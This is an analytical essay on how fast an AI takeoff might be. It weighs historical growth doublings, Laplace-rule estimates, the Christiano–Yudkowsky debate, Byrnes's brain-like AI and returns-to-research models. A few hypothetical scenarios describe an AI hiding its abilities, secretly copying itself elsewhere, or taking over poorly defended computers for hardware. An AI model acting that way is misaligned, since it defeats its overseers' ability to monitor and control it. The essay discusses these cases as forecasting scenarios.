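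One of these guesses affects the choice between Hanson's eras and an accelerating curve. McEvedy and Jones put world population in the year 1 about 100 million below its level in the year 1000, and defended the figure by saying that it fitted better on an exponential curve. In DeLong's figures, population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in the year 1, 265 million in 1000 and 425 million in 1500. Annual growth averages about 0.04 per cent before the year 1 and 0.06 per cent from then to 1500, which suggests acceleration. But if population had already reached 265 million in the year 1, growth would have slowed after that from 0.04 to 0.03 per cent.

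Some archaeological evidence suggests that population growth sped up suddenly in particular regions. *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability* (2026) estimates that population growth in northern South America rose from 0.8 per cent a century to 11 per cent about 3,600 years ago. But the study's model assumes two steady growth rates with a break between them, so it could not have detected a gradual acceleration. Even if the break is real, growth for the world as a whole could have sped up smoothly, because breaks could have come at different dates in different regions.

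### Doublings without a slower one first

AI Impacts applied Christiano's test to the past by looking for times when world output doubled in n years without having previously doubled in 4n years, and found two. Output doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming began, and it had probably never before doubled in as few as 24,000 years. It doubled again in the thousand years to 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.

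The Industrial Revolution counts as a slow transition under this test, because earlier doublings had already become steadily faster. One episode came close to counting as a fast transition. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before that. However, it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, and AI Impacts thinks the episode may be a different kind of case because output fell between 1100 and 1300.

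Both exceptions come from the part of the record with the worst data. If nearly all the growth between 10,000 and 4000 BC came after 8000 BC, output had already doubled in 4,000 years, and the later case is not an exception. Christiano had meant his threshold to describe growth more abrupt than any plausible precedent. He agreed he had been wrong when he heard about these two cases, though he suspected that better data would make both accelerations look more gradual.

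### From precedents to a probability

The general form of Laplace's rule of succession turns a short record into a probability. If an outcome has occurred s times in n trials, the chance that it occurs on the next trial is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first trial, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a forecaster who has seen only a few trials never puts the chance of success at 0 or 100 per cent.

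Suppose we apply Laplace's rule of succession to two trials, the transitions to farming and to industry. Farming broke the pattern of a slower doubling coming before a faster one, and industry did not, so the rule gives a chance of (1 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 1/2, that the next transition will break it. The rule also gives 1/2 with no trials, so these two transitions don't change the estimate.

She could instead count every doubling as a trial. Roodman's series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, which is about 15 doublings. With AI Impacts' two exceptions, the chance that the next doubling is also an exception is 3/17, or 18 per cent.

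| What she counts as a trial | Trials | Breaks | Chance on the next trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great transitions | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Great transitions, if better data remove the farming break | 2 | 0 | 25% |
| Doublings since 10,000 BC | 15 | 2 | 18% |
| Doublings in all three of Hanson's eras | 26 | 2 | 11% |
| Doublings since 3000 BC | 13 | 0 | 7% |
| Years since 10,000 BC | About 12,000 | 2 | 0.025% |

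The 50 per cent applies only if there is another great transition, whereas the 18 per cent is the chance that the next doubling breaks the pattern. The same method gives a 58 per cent chance of at least one break in the next five doublings. A break would not necessarily be a hard takeoff. The fastest doubling so far took about 15 years, so a doubling in three and a half years would count as a break.

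Two arguments favor counting doublings of the economy rather than years. Christiano has argued that the wait for the next acceleration tends to depend on how fast the economy is already growing, so each doubling should carry a significant chance of one. Hanson suggests that a larger economy may have more chances to discover a new way of growing, which would also make a year today count for more than a year in 5000 BC. But most doublings happened in the middle of an era, when nothing like the arrival of farming was under way, so they are weak evidence about how abrupt such a transition would be. The great transitions are more like takeoff, but there have been only two, so a forecaster should hardly change her prior based on the historical record.

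### A base rate of zero

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom remarks that the base rate for a transition as fast and as large as his fast or moderate takeoff is zero, since nothing like it has happened outside myth and religion. AI Impacts' result doesn't contradict this, because it measures speed relative to earlier growth, while Bostrom measures it in calendar time. When the economy doubled in 1,000 years after previously taking 6,000, the change was abrupt relative to earlier growth but extremely slow in calendar time.

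The absence of any hard takeoff in the historical record is weaker evidence for soft takeoff than it seems, because a takeoff lasting ten years has no precedent either. World output has never doubled in four years, and both of the transitions to faster growth that Hanson identifies took centuries or longer. The lack of precedent therefore counts against both kinds of takeoff, as does a general suspicion of wild claims.

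Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, thought the remark might be substantial evidence and that Bostrom had passed over it too quickly. She suggested counting only the times when people had reasons as good as today's to expect an explosive transition. If this is the first such time, the lack of past explosions may be irrelevant, but if there have been many and no explosion followed, people should hesitate to believe the argument now.

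Counting past false alarms could greatly lower the prior probability of a growth explosion. Under Laplace's rule, the chance is 1/2 with no earlier occasions and 1/7, or about 14 per cent, after five false alarms. It is hard to decide which cases to count. Von Foerster's forecast failed, for example, but it came from fitting a curve to population figures, which is a different kind of reason from expecting AI to do its own research.

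### Whether output is the right measure

All these counts use world output, which Kokotajlo thinks is a poor guide to takeoff. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he argues that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and that this could easily come before growth speeds up.

New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run can't replace ordinary workers, but it might be worth the money as the power behind a political faction. Speeding up the economy also requires designing products, building factories and competing with established firms, which could take years longer than winning a war or an election. Rival governments might also keep their best AI off the market.

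Kokotajlo describes two futures in which economic output is a misleading guide to how suddenly AI advances. In one, AI research advances gradually and produces plenty of warnings, but companies take years to put each advance to use. By the time the early systems have spread, far better ones exist, and growth jumps from 3 per cent a year to 300 per cent with no period at 30 per cent in between. In the other, a government gathers the country's computing power and abruptly creates a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon outmanoeuvres its opponents, but its high price means that it speeds up the economy only slowly, and output doubles in four years before it doubles in one.

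*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* uses European expansion as its historical example. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, although world output still seemed to be on its old trend. Christiano replied in the comments that growth was already unusual by then, especially in the leading countries. Britain's population grew by 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39 per cent between 1500 and 1700. Even 0.14 per cent was fast for the time. If world population had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have increased about 4,000-fold, but the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold.

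Kokotajlo replied that an observer couldn't have been confident that a new era had begun until around 1700, when the decisive events were already over. But he accepted that the example supported him less than he had thought. The two still disagreed when they later discussed the essay. Christiano expected growth to speed up before the point of no return, partly because companies could develop AI products so quickly that each version would affect the economy before a much better one replaced it.

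Rapid progress can also fail to show up in output figures because of how statisticians calculate them. Suppose AI makes half the goods in a typical basket ten times cheaper and doesn't change the price of the other half. The basket then costs 55 per cent of its old price, so the same money buys 1.8 times as much as before. If that half becomes 10,000 times cheaper instead, the same money still buys only about twice as much as before.

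The opposite problem is that steady technical progress can look sudden in the total, as in the earlier example of an economy with a small AI part that grows fivefold a year. Replying to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano worked out where the boundary lies if AI output simply adds to human output. Suppose the AI part multiplies by k every year and the rest stays constant. The first one-year doubling of the total begins when the AI part reaches 1/(k − 2) of the rest, and over the four years before that moment the total grows by a factor of roughly:

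(k − 1) / (k − 2)

If AI output triples every year, total output almost doubles over the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, and a little growth in the rest of the economy is enough to complete a four-year doubling in time. If AI output grows 2.5-fold a year, total output nearly triples over those four years and takeoff is clearly slow. If AI output grows much more than threefold a year, the four-year doubling comes too late and takeoff counts as fast.

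Christiano thought that AI's output was then more than tripling each year, but he expected several things to make takeoff slower than this model implies. People and AI will probably produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone, so AI will raise output earlier. AI research also requires computers and experiments, which companies can't double as quickly as they can copy software. However, companies might assign half of their AI systems to AI research, where few humans work. Progress could then speed up once AI does the work of millions of people, long before it does the work of billions.

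After weighing these considerations, Christiano raised his credence in a fast takeoff, by his own definition, from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. He put most of that probability on cases close to the boundary, such as one in which world output grows by 90 per cent over four years and then doubles in the fifth. His credence in the most abrupt kind of takeoff fell below 10 per cent.

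## The arguments for gradual and for rapid takeoff

Besides the record of growth, Christiano has an argument about competition for expecting a gradual takeoff. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Many well-funded developers want AI to be as useful as possible, so they quickly adopt any change that would make it much more useful.
2. A slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the full version, so somebody builds the worse one first.
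3. AI slightly worse than overwhelmingly powerful AI would still be powerful enough to transform the economy and warfare.

He concludes that very powerful AI will change the world before overwhelmingly powerful AI exists. For example, he expects AI that can raise economic growth to 50 per cent a year to come before AI that can raise it to 100 per cent, probably by some years.

Hanson had already argued for gradual change in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. Astral Codex Ten illustrates his view with gears, steam engines and railways. Each invention helped people make the next, and the world industrialised over decades rather than at any single moment. Hanson expected AI to begin as computer copies of human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying, so that part of his forecast now looks unlikely, but his point about inventions building on each other doesn't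 depend on it.

Christiano's second premise gives the order of events but not the time between them. Yudkowsky agreed that a nuclear pile was almost critical before it was critical, but said the gap was only an hour. An AI half as able comes two years earlier if ability doubles every two years, but only a week earlier if it doubles every week. Christiano's argument for a gap of years rests partly on competition. In a later exchange with Yudkowsky, he said that the more people have searched a field, the more confident he is that doing much better will take a lot of work. He thought this was an extremely strong regularity in big industries such as semiconductors and machine learning.

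Yudkowsky mainly objects to the third premise. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he argues that 95 per cent of a technology need not have even 10 per cent of the effect. No earlier company had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, and no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Amazon example partly reflects how markets work, since a bookseller slightly worse than Amazon may lose most of its customers, but the number of books people buy online can still rise gradually. The example is therefore stronger evidence that one AI project could end up far ahead of the others than that AI as a whole will leap. Bitcoin is a better example of a leap, though it came from a much smaller field than AI.

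Yudkowsky also expects weaker AI to have little visible effect. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval takes months, and regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road. AI might also hide its abilities. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI whose IQ starts at 200 and doubles every six months. It needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, so its best strategy is to seem harmless for a year. Its steady progress would then look like a sudden leap to everyone else. Sarma and colleagues find that people who expect gradual takeoff mostly think AI's abilities and its use in the economy will grow together, while people who expect rapid takeoff think the two could grow at different rates.

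If Christiano is right, AI should attract enormous investment well before it is overwhelmingly powerful, as large language models have. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, judged in 2025 that this evidence favours gradual takeoff by about 2 to 1. Heavy investment is compatible with a rapid takeoff, but people who expected one had no reason to predict it. A forecaster who gave hard takeoff a 20 per cent probability would therefore lower it to 11 per cent. She shouldn't then also apply Christiano's ratio of 3 to 2 for AI revenue, because revenue and investment are largely the same evidence.

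### From chimpanzee to human

Human evolution is the best-known example of intelligence rapidly becoming far more powerful. Chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of our DNA, but only humans build spaceships. Astral Codex Ten notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, yet only the second increase led to mathematics and nuclear weapons. If AI works the same way, it could improve for years with modest effects and then gain a huge range of abilities from one more improvement.

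In 2008 Yudkowsky was cautious about this argument. *Hard takeoff* calls the gap between humans and chimpanzees a light suggestion that general intelligence has a threshold, much as a machine can become far more powerful when its last gear is added. He admitted that the two species separated long enough ago for many adaptations to have accumulated. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, another post from the debate, he guessed that one improvement had led to another. For example, getting better at modelling other members of the group may have helped our ancestors to model themselves.

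A chain of improvements can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten puts the step from chimpanzee to human at seven million years, or 1.4 per cent of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when many kinds of animals first appeared. The same share of the roughly 70 years of AI research is about one year. Astral Codex Ten admits that the comparison is forced. The step from chimpanzee to human also had intermediate stages, such as *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species that probably had language and spread across most of the Old World but had no mathematics.

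Christiano replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not scientific ability. Chimpanzees survive and reproduce without making much technology, so a few simple changes might have made them much better at making it, yet never have been selected. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Once it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. AI companies are looking for the abilities that evolution didn't select for, so they are less likely to leave such an easy improvement unused.

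Christiano also points out that his explanation limits how much human evolution can prove. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, even if intelligence improves smoothly when someone works on it, there was a 50 per cent chance that evolution would neglect these skills and then produce a leap. The leap had at most a 100 per cent chance if intelligence has a threshold, so the likelihood ratio is at most:

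1 / 0.5 = 2

This would raise a 20 per cent credence in hard takeoff to 33 per cent at most. If she gives Christiano's explanation only a 10 per cent chance, the ratio could reach 10 and her credence 71 per cent. The argument's strength therefore depends on how surprising the leap would have been without a threshold.

Yudkowsky thinks Christiano has explained away too much. Whatever evolution was selecting for, it produced human generality by adding relatively few genes to an animal adapted to a chimpanzee's way of life. This shows that a small change in design can bring a very large gain in ability, and AI developers might find a similar change. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo adds that humans may also be slow to notice breakthroughs. If developers overlook a simple improvement for years, finding it could cause a leap despite the competition between them.

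AI Impacts questions whether individual intelligence explains the gap between humans and chimpanzees at all. Humans may owe much of their success to language and to sharing discoveries in large groups. In that case, a somewhat better AI might not be as far ahead of its predecessor as humans are ahead of chimpanzees, especially since AI can already learn from human culture.

Language models test the analogy. If AI below human level were like a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless in an office, whereas Christiano's view implies that it should be useful much earlier because its developers train it to be. Language models were writing marketing copy and helping programmers while they were still much worse than people at many other things. This favours Christiano but doesn't rule out a later leap. In 2021 Yudkowsky accepted that GPT-3 was in some ways more general than an animal at a comparable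 stage, but he called its generality shallow and thought a deeper kind remained undiscovered.

### A threshold of generality

A threshold could also exist because large projects need many skills at once. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear power plant, which required people to master physics, chemistry, metallurgy and the behaviour of heat. A creature that excelled at three of these but was hopeless at the fourth could not have built the plant. An AI whose skills improve steadily might therefore suddenly become able to carry out such projects alone when its weakest skill becomes good enough.

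By then, many of its other skills would be far better than necessary. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars. By the time they are safe enough to drive everywhere, they may be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so cycling could suddenly become safer when they replace human drivers.

AI Impacts answers that AI usually doesn't have to replace a person all at once. People can supply the skills it lacks, with some loss of efficiency. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that take equal time, and AI does its share instantly and for free.

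| Tasks that AI can do | Output of one worker |
|---|---|
| None | 1 times the old output |
| 5 | 2 times |
| 8 | 5 times |
| 9 | 10 times |
| All 10 | No longer limited by human time |

Employers would notice AI's effects long before it could do the whole job, as Christiano expects. But automating the last task raises output the most, because further output then depends only on how many copies of the AI people can run. Even after years of visible progress, there can therefore be a sharp change when AI becomes general enough to do every task. The change is smaller if the AI is expensive to run or if another part of the work, such as laboratory experiments, still takes time.

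Christiano expected AI to become general long before it became transformative. Language models are evidence for this view, since a single model could translate, write and program while it was still unreliable at all three. If generality came only at the end, we would expect powerful AI for separate tasks and then a sudden combination of them. There may still be a threshold for working alone on long projects. In that case, AI would need human help with most large projects, then stop needing it within a short time. So far, language models have progressed from short tasks to longer ones over several years, which is more likely if there is no sharp threshold.

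### A missing insight

Another possibility is that AI lacks one important idea. Yudkowsky points out that the Wright brothers' prototypes were gliders without engines, not planes that flew 80 per cent slower. Similarly, the makers of the first atomic bomb developed a different way of releasing energy rather than enlarging an ordinary bomb. On this view, the first transformative AI will come from someone who discovers how to make machines truly intelligent, and adding computing power to existing methods won't be enough.

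Yudkowsky's best example from AI is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading human Go player in 2016. Most of its components were already familiar, and he says it contained only a little innovation, yet it was far ahead of earlier Go programs. A developer who has almost all the technology may therefore need only one more idea to make a large jump in performance.

AI Impacts describes a stronger version, in which intelligence depends on one simple algorithm. Evolution seems to have found human intelligence quickly, and the kinds of thinking needed for Go could conceivably be enough for most intellectual work. But few of the many simple things people have invented caused large jumps. AI Impacts would therefore find the argument convincing only given strong reasons to think both that intelligence is exceptionally simple and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

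Yudkowsky thought Christiano's view allowed for a secret like the Wright brothers' only in a tiny industry where the invention was worth almost nothing at first. Christiano made the milder claim that small ideas rarely have big effects without a lot of further work, especially in fields that many people have searched. This is a good reason to doubt the comparison between AI and early aviation. AlphaGo is harder to dismiss, but AI Impacts notes that a jump in game-playing performance matters more if people had already put a lot of effort into improving on the same measure.

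*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that the record of language models counts strongly against a rapid takeoff. As developers increased computing power and data by a factor of more than a million, performance improved along smooth, predictable curves. But someone who believes in a missing insight would also expect smooth curves until it is found. Suppose a forecaster gives such curves a 95 per cent chance if there is no missing insight and a 70 per cent chance if there is one. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.4 in favour of the gradual view, and a 20 per cent credence in a missing insight falls only to about 16 per cent.

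The evidence for a missing insight would be much stronger if a small group developed a new method that quickly beat the best language models at many valuable tasks, using far less computing power. No language model has done that, and the strongest have come from companies that train on enormous amounts of hardware.

### Computing power waiting for better software

An overhang occurs when one ingredient of a technology advances faster than the others, so that later progress in the slower ingredients has a sudden, large effect. *Hard takeoff* argues that computers have advanced faster than AI theory. A processor at the time performed about two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires about 100 times a second at most, so the processor was about 20 million times faster at sequential steps. If researchers learned to use that speed for thinking, the pace of high-quality thought could rise abruptly.

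An AI could also suddenly gain more hardware. Yudkowsky imagines a program on a thousand processors that would need 50 years to complete the improvements it has planned. It takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or finds profitable work and rents more computers with the proceeds. If 10,000 times as much computing power made its research only ten times faster, the 50 years would become five, even if none of the improvements sped up the rest. Yudkowsky compares the process to adding uranium to a nuclear pile. He notes that human ancestors took about five million years to increase their brain size fivefold, while a successful AI might expand onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

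Another reason many copies might appear at once is that training an AI usually takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. The hardware that trained the first human-level system could therefore immediately run many copies of it.

AI Impacts objects that developers would already be using huge amounts of hardware if more of it brought such large gains. Copying software can make a jump larger, but it doesn't usually cause one. When a company releases a better audio player, millions of computers can run it the same day, but most of them already have one that is only slightly worse. Human-level AI would likewise replace AI just below human level, unless something else had already caused a leap.

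Language models have made it less plausible that large amounts of useful computing power sit idle. Companies now spend heavily on chips and compete for them. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that when Elon Musk's xAI could not make use of its Colossus 1 data centre, it arranged to hand the centre over to Anthropic. This behaviour is more likely if developers exploit every easy improvement, as Christiano expects, than if large amounts of useful computing power go unnoticed.

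But busy computers can still be an overhang. If a new algorithm needed a thousandth of the computing power for the same work, every data centre could do a thousand times as much of that work as soon as it switched. The boom in language models has made this overhang larger, because a better algorithm would now have many more chips to run on. So heavy demand for chips is evidence against an AI growing by finding idle computers, but not against it growing by using computers much more efficiently.

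### AI that designs its successor

The argument Yudkowsky most wanted to discuss with Christiano is about AI doing AI research. Humans have never been able to rewrite their own brains, test the new versions and keep the best. *Hard takeoff* predicts a jump when AI understands AI theory as well as human researchers do. By then it could rewrite both a leading AI textbook and its own program.

Yudkowsky illustrates the effect of faster thinking with minds that run a million times as fast as ours. They would experience a year in 31 seconds, and the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing in about 21 hours. If human engineers needed a year and a half for the next generation of computer chips, these minds could do the same thinking in 47 seconds. They would still have to wait for factories and experiments, so the chips would take longer than 47 seconds, but there is little reason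 to expect them to take another year and a half.

Christiano argues that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it, so self-improvement could end in runaway growth without starting suddenly. AI Impacts adds that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast and strong enough to dominate the world. Whether AI self-improvement becomes an exception depends on how quickly each improvement makes the next one easier.

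Yudkowsky replies that the mediocre stage might happen inside one company and have no visible effect. He describes an AI that helps a laboratory with a dozen small experiments. The next version works on itself, and the excited developers give it ten times as much computing power. It produces a more deeply general AI, which realises that it should hide its abilities and secretly builds a copy of itself elsewhere. A weaker version comes before each stronger one, but nobody outside gets much warning. He offers this as one possible course of events and says his case does not depend on its details.

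Christiano argues that people will use AI for parts of AI research long before it can do all of it. This has happened with language models, starting with tools that completed programmers' code. Yudkowsky's view allowed for such tools but made it less likely that they would become a large business. We can't tell from the early tools how long AI will remain mediocre at research. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, predicts that AI research will accelerate so much that the world changes radically within months. Sarma and colleagues say that even this scenario may be consistent with gradual takeoff, because AI can move through the intermediate stages quickly without skipping any.

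### Byrnes's brain in a basement

Most people in the current debate assume that superintelligence will develop from large language models. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, thinks it will come from a different kind of AI that learns more like a human brain. He expects this AI to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within two years, and possibly within a week.

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It contains about 100 million similar repeating units, and he believes they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The design of the whole brain has to fit into a fairly small genome, yet people learned to farm, do science and build rockets without any change to that design. Nobody understands the algorithm well enough to reproduce it on a computer. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple and extremely powerful method that AI researchers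 have yet to find.

He thinks training such an AI to human level would take about one gaming graphics card and roughly a thousandth of the computing power used to train language models in 2022. He expects that once the method does anything impressive, researchers would need only 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence. By his account, *AI 2027* puts the same step at millions of person-years.

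The gap between these estimates comes from how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human writing, so they become useful early, but Byrnes doubts that imitation can take them far beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself. That makes it hard for it to become useful at all, but one that could reach human understanding this way could probably go beyond it. He compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned games by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, and going far beyond that took little more.

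This would be a sharp takeoff even without self-improvement. Byrnes refers to a formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = effort that goes into improving AI / difficulty of improving it

In *AI 2027*, the difficulty of making progress keeps rising, but research effort rises even faster because AI does the research. Byrnes instead expects the difficulty to drop sharply once someone has the right method. If it falls to a hundredth of what it was, the same researchers make progress a hundred times as fast. AI would eventually join the research too, but he thinks the most important part of the takeoff would be over by then.

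Byrnes accepts that very profitable technologies rarely appear through a sudden breakthrough that could have come years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, but none of these came from a field with a budget close to AI's. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem still unsolved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. He thinks such a problem can have a simple answer that still takes people a very long time to find. He doesn't expect language models to find the new kind of AI by themselves, because he predicts they will remain ordinary research tools, like search engines.

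### Greenblatt's reply and the 3 per cent

Greenblatt replied in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* that a new kind of AI would also have weaker versions first. Developers would probably combine an early version with language models and train it on human writing, which would make it useful sooner. They would also run it on large clusters before they learned to make it efficient. He expects someone to train a system that could automate large parts of AI research on a large cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

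He doesn't think a simple idea has to lead to quick progress either. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but researchers still needed many years to get from the basic idea to today's systems. The brain also seems to him more complicated than a language model.

Byrnes challenged believers in gradual takeoff to name the obstacle that would keep a new method impressive but short of superintelligence for years. Greenblatt's answer is inefficiency. To match a top expert, an early version might need a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take a lot of research. Byrnes thinks that once researchers understood the brain in outline, they could close the gap faster by using the details in some 100,000 neuroscience papers. Greenblatt considers that possible but unlikely.

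Proponents of gradual and rapid takeoff also disagree about what games show. One version of AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go, went from about the level of the 1,000th best human to somewhat above the best in 25 hours of training. But the field took many years to get Go and chess programs through the range of human ability. A forecaster who looks at one training run will therefore expect a much faster takeoff than one who looks at the field's progress.

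Greenblatt estimated how much computing power it takes to go from a skilled player to one far better than any human, a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations (a measure of how widely human players differ). From AlphaZero's results, he thought this would take 30 to 300 times as much. He expected AI in general to gain less, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase around the level of top humans, the subject of Greenblatt (2025), in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*. At that rate, the same gain would require:

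10^(5.5 / 1.2) ≈ 40,000 times as much

Part of this increase could come from better algorithms instead of chips. But the difference between 30 and 40,000 shows how much the speed of takeoff depends on whether AI research resembles Go.

Greenblatt gave Byrnes's kind of scenario a probability of maybe 3 per cent. In this scenario, a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in less than two weeks, before any larger and better-funded group has created powerful AI. Greenblatt assumed that other groups were not deliberately holding back their progress for a long period, for example because of regulation. He said that his estimate wasn't very stable, and that for an actual forecast he would go slightly higher out of respect for people who disagreed.

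The 3 per cent excludes many hard takeoffs, so it is not the probability of hard takeoff. It would exclude a hard takeoff in which the small team took six months, or one in which a large company took two weeks with 100,000 chips. Byrnes's own forecast, which allows up to two years, only partly overlaps with the scenario given 3 per cent. Greenblatt separately gave about a 10 per cent chance of a sudden advance, worth at least two years of AI progress, before AI can fully automate AI research. His usual estimate for takeoff was between six months and a few years, which includes some hard takeoffs.

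Progress in language models tests Byrnes's view only indirectly, because he doesn't regard them as early versions of the AI he has in mind. He predicts that they will never found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. If they do, his scenario becomes much less likely, since AI will already have transformed the world before any brain-like system arrives. His view would gain support if a little-known system that needs only a few dozen chips overtook language models in many fields within months, which is far less probable on Greenblatt's view. The absence of such a system so far is hardly evidence against Byrnes, because in June 2025 he guessed that superintelligence was probably 5 to 25 years away and would arrive with almost no warning.

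## When AI that improves AI speeds up and when it stalls

Byrnes expects a rapid takeoff even if AI does none of the research. Most other people who expect one think that AI will do it, and recent models of that process usually start from the same equation as Li and colleagues' model:

rate of improvement = k × A^r

A is AI's level of ability, k is a constant and r is the returns exponent. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before, so doublings slow down when r is below 1, take equal time when r is 1 and speed up when r is above 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year. Ten doublings raise A about 1,000-fold.

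| Returns exponent | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1,023 years | Never |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 75 years | Never |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 14 years | Never |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | Never |
| 1.1 | 0.93 | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | Just under 2 years | 2 years |

When r is above 1, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure anyone in the field expects AI's abilities to become infinite. Something would stop the growth first, but the curve could still be accurate over a very large range of abilities.

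An exponent above 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a hard takeoff. The earlier example of AI that doubles in ability every month has an exponent of exactly 1 and still goes through a hard takeoff. If the first doubling takes ten years and A has to rise 1,000-fold, an exponent of 2 gives a soft takeoff of 20 years. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws a similar distinction with a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices faster progress. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, for example because research has become more productive.

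### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent in most recent work comes from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The returns to parallel effort, λ, are at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.6 times as fast. The last parameter, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

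With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β. This is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so steady growth requires more and more researchers, as it does for world output. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the exponent is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

AI changes the result because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software and C for the computing power that developers devote to research. Once AI does all the research, the number of researchers is C × A. Putting this in place of L gives:

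rate of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If computing power stays fixed, this is the equation at the start of the section, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if the extra researchers more than make up for harder problems.

Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2. When efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles too, which multiplies the pace of research by 1.62. But ideas get harder to find, so a given amount of research yields 0.71 times the percentage gain it did before. The growth rate therefore rises by about 15 per cent with every doubling. If λ were 0.4, it would instead fall by about 7 per cent.

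Ord notes that this model describes an efficiency explosion, because A measures how efficiently AI runs, not how intelligent it is. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. The model also assumes that AI has already replaced every human researcher.

### Estimates of the returns

Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which many of them call r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort to date. The ratio and the returns exponent pass 1 at the same point but otherwise differ. A ratio of 2 gives an exponent of 1.5 if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, but only 1.2 if λ is 0.4 and β is 0.2.

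Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made one of the best-known estimates in their 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They compared how fast software improved in several fields with how fast research inputs grew, and put the ratio between 1 and 4. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists this alongside his own estimate and those of Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill. The last column below converts each ratio to a returns exponent on the generous assumption that λ is 1.

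| Estimate | Based on | λ/β (range) | Returns exponent if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of software | 1 to 4 | 1.0 to 1.75 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | 1.17 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12) | 0.80 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) | 1.47 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) | 1.21 |
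| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) | 1.07 |

If λ is 0.5 instead of 1, every exponent moves halfway towards 1. Most central estimates point to acceleration, but that acceleration could be slow. With an exponent of 1.17 and a first doubling that takes a year, ten doublings take about six years, compared with ten at a steady pace.

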